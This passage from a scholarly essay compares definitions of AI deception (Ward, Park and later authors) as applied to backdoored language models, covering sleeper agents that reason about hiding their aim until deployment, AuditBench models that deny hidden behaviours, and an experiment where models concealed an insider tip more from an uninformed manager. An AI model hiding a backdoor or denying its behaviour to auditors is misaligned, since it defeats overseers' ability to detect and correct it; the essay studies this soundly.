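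The strictest control tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Felix Binder and colleagues, whose work is summarized in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), trained other models on records of a model's behaviour. The model still predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did, which suggests that it had information they lacked. But the study tested ordinary tendencies, not backdoors, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapter would pass this test.

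Even a model with some access to its own states can invent an answer when asked about them. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given model was then in the same state, so any choice already made would have been the same in every run. But when asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When the prompt had given them a secret choice, they reported it correctly in all 160 cases. A backdoor is more like a choice given in the prompt, because it exists before anyone asks about it. But a model asked why it wrote insecure code earlier may still make up a reason when it answers.

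The controls suggest that at least some of these reports are not guesses. Models often have usable information about their general habits. The evidence that they have such information is weaker for habits that need a trigger, and weakest for the trigger itself.

### Two definitions of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of deception for AI in 2023 that keeps belief and intention. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets it out, one agent deceives another about a claim if:

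1. the first agent intentionally causes the second one's decision;
2. the second agent has a false belief about the claim;
3. the first agent does not believe the claim.

The definition of belief and intention is based on behaviour, so it doesn't require a conscious mind. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome gives it enough reason to choose its action over an alternative. For example, a weak agent might act like a strong one because its opponent attacks only the weak. If this fools the opponent into holding back, the weak agent has deceived it.

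In 2024, Peter Park and co-authors defined deception more broadly, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov points out that this definition doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or goals of its own. It covers a poker program that bluffs and a chatbot that flatters its users.

Both definitions require a false belief. Suppose a user has seen a model write only safe code and believes it has no hidden behaviour. When the user asks, the model says it has none.

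If the model can't report its backdoor, Ward's definition suggests a simple test, which is to tell the model that an audit has found a backdoor and then ask again whether it has one. If it now says yes, then by Ward's standard it had believed it had no backdoor, so its earlier answer was a mistake and not deception. If it says no whatever it is told, it has no belief on the subject and meets the third condition. But an answer that never changes is no evidence that the model intends to influence anyone. Under Ward's definition, the model isn't deceiving in either case, just as Boomer isn't deceiving during the miniseries under the traditional definition.

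By Park's definition, this model is deceptive if an attacker planted the backdoor and relied on users to trust the model, because the users' false belief is then systematic and serves the attacker's purpose. The French-switching model is a more doubtful case because nobody gains from users' mistake, though they may be wrong about that model too. As with functional deception, meeting Park's definition doesn't make the model itself the deceiver.

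The answer may change when the trigger appears and the model presents insecure code as sound. The user then has a second false belief, that the code is secure. A model that can't report its backdoor may still recognize a security hole, so it could meet Ward's third condition for the code but not for the backdoor. Boomer is in a similar position in "Litmus", when she lies about Tyrol but is sincere about Troy.

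The AuditBench models are of the second kind: they can report a hidden behaviour but deny it. Their denials are systematic and serve to hide something, so they count as deception by Park's definition. Ward's definition is harder to apply because it depends on what the model believes. The adapter's success suggests that the information is present, but the adapter also changes the model, so the changed model's reports don't prove what the original believes. The denial might also be a trained reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes strategic deception from this reflexive kind and argues that the difference depends on the model's beliefs, which are hard to establish because they change so easily with context.

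Shkolnikov tried a way to separate the two. He had models play a stock trader who had used an inside tip, then asked whether they had received non-public information. The manager reading the answer already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. The models leaned more towards concealment when she didn't know, by 33 percentage points for one model and 13 for the other. The effect depended heavily on the wording, and one phrasing of the question reduced it to 8 points and 1 point.

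These models therefore behaved somewhat differently when the listener was ignorant. If an AuditBench model denied its behaviour just as firmly to someone who had already read its training data, the denial would look like a reflex. If it denied the behaviour only to people it could fool, the denial would count as deception under Ward's definition.

Some of the sleeper agent models that Hubinger and co-authors trained are of a third kind, because they reason about concealment. Before answering, they wrote out private reasoning about hiding their aim until people began to use them. They are deceptive by Park's definition, and they seem to meet Ward's three conditions, since they don't believe what they want users to believe and they want to be trusted so that they will be put into use. But this holds only if the reasoning produces the answer. Researchers could check by changing the reasoning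 and seeing whether the answer changes.

| Kind of model | Ward and co-authors | Park and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot report its backdoor | Not deception | Deception, if someone planted the backdoor and relies on users' trust |
| Can report it but denies it | Deception only if it denies in order to influence the listener | Deception |
| Reasons about concealment | Deception, if the reasoning produces the answer | Deception |

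Shkolnikov objects to the last case. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. The sleeper agent models learned to reason about concealment from examples researchers gave them. In his own experiment, an aim and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than an explicit instruction to hide it. The instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other.

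This is a good reason not to say the models invented deception, but a weaker reason to deny that they deceive. A man who learned to swindle from his father still swindles people. Ward's definition depends on whether an aim explains what the agent does, not on where the aim came from.

### Later definitions

Researchers have not settled on either approach. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Newer papers on language models usually define it, but their definitions differ on the role of intention.

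*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition of deception, because researchers don't agree on whether intention is a useful idea for language models. It borrows a functional account from Krstić, in whose example Venetian women misled men without knowing it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This is stricter than Ward's third condition, since a model that was unsure whether it had a backdoor would not qualify.

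*AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception without requiring intention. Under its functional definition, a signal must change people's behaviour in the signaller's favour and produce a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own. A model that sincerely reports having no backdoor would therefore not count as deceptive under this definition either. The prisoner in Sartre's story is harder to exclude, because he believed that what he told the guards was false.

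Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intention both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. The objective may come from outside the system, so a model that follows someone else's plan can still be deceitful. Under this definition, a model that can't report its backdoor is not deceitful when it says it has none, unless it has the information in some other form and intends to mislead.
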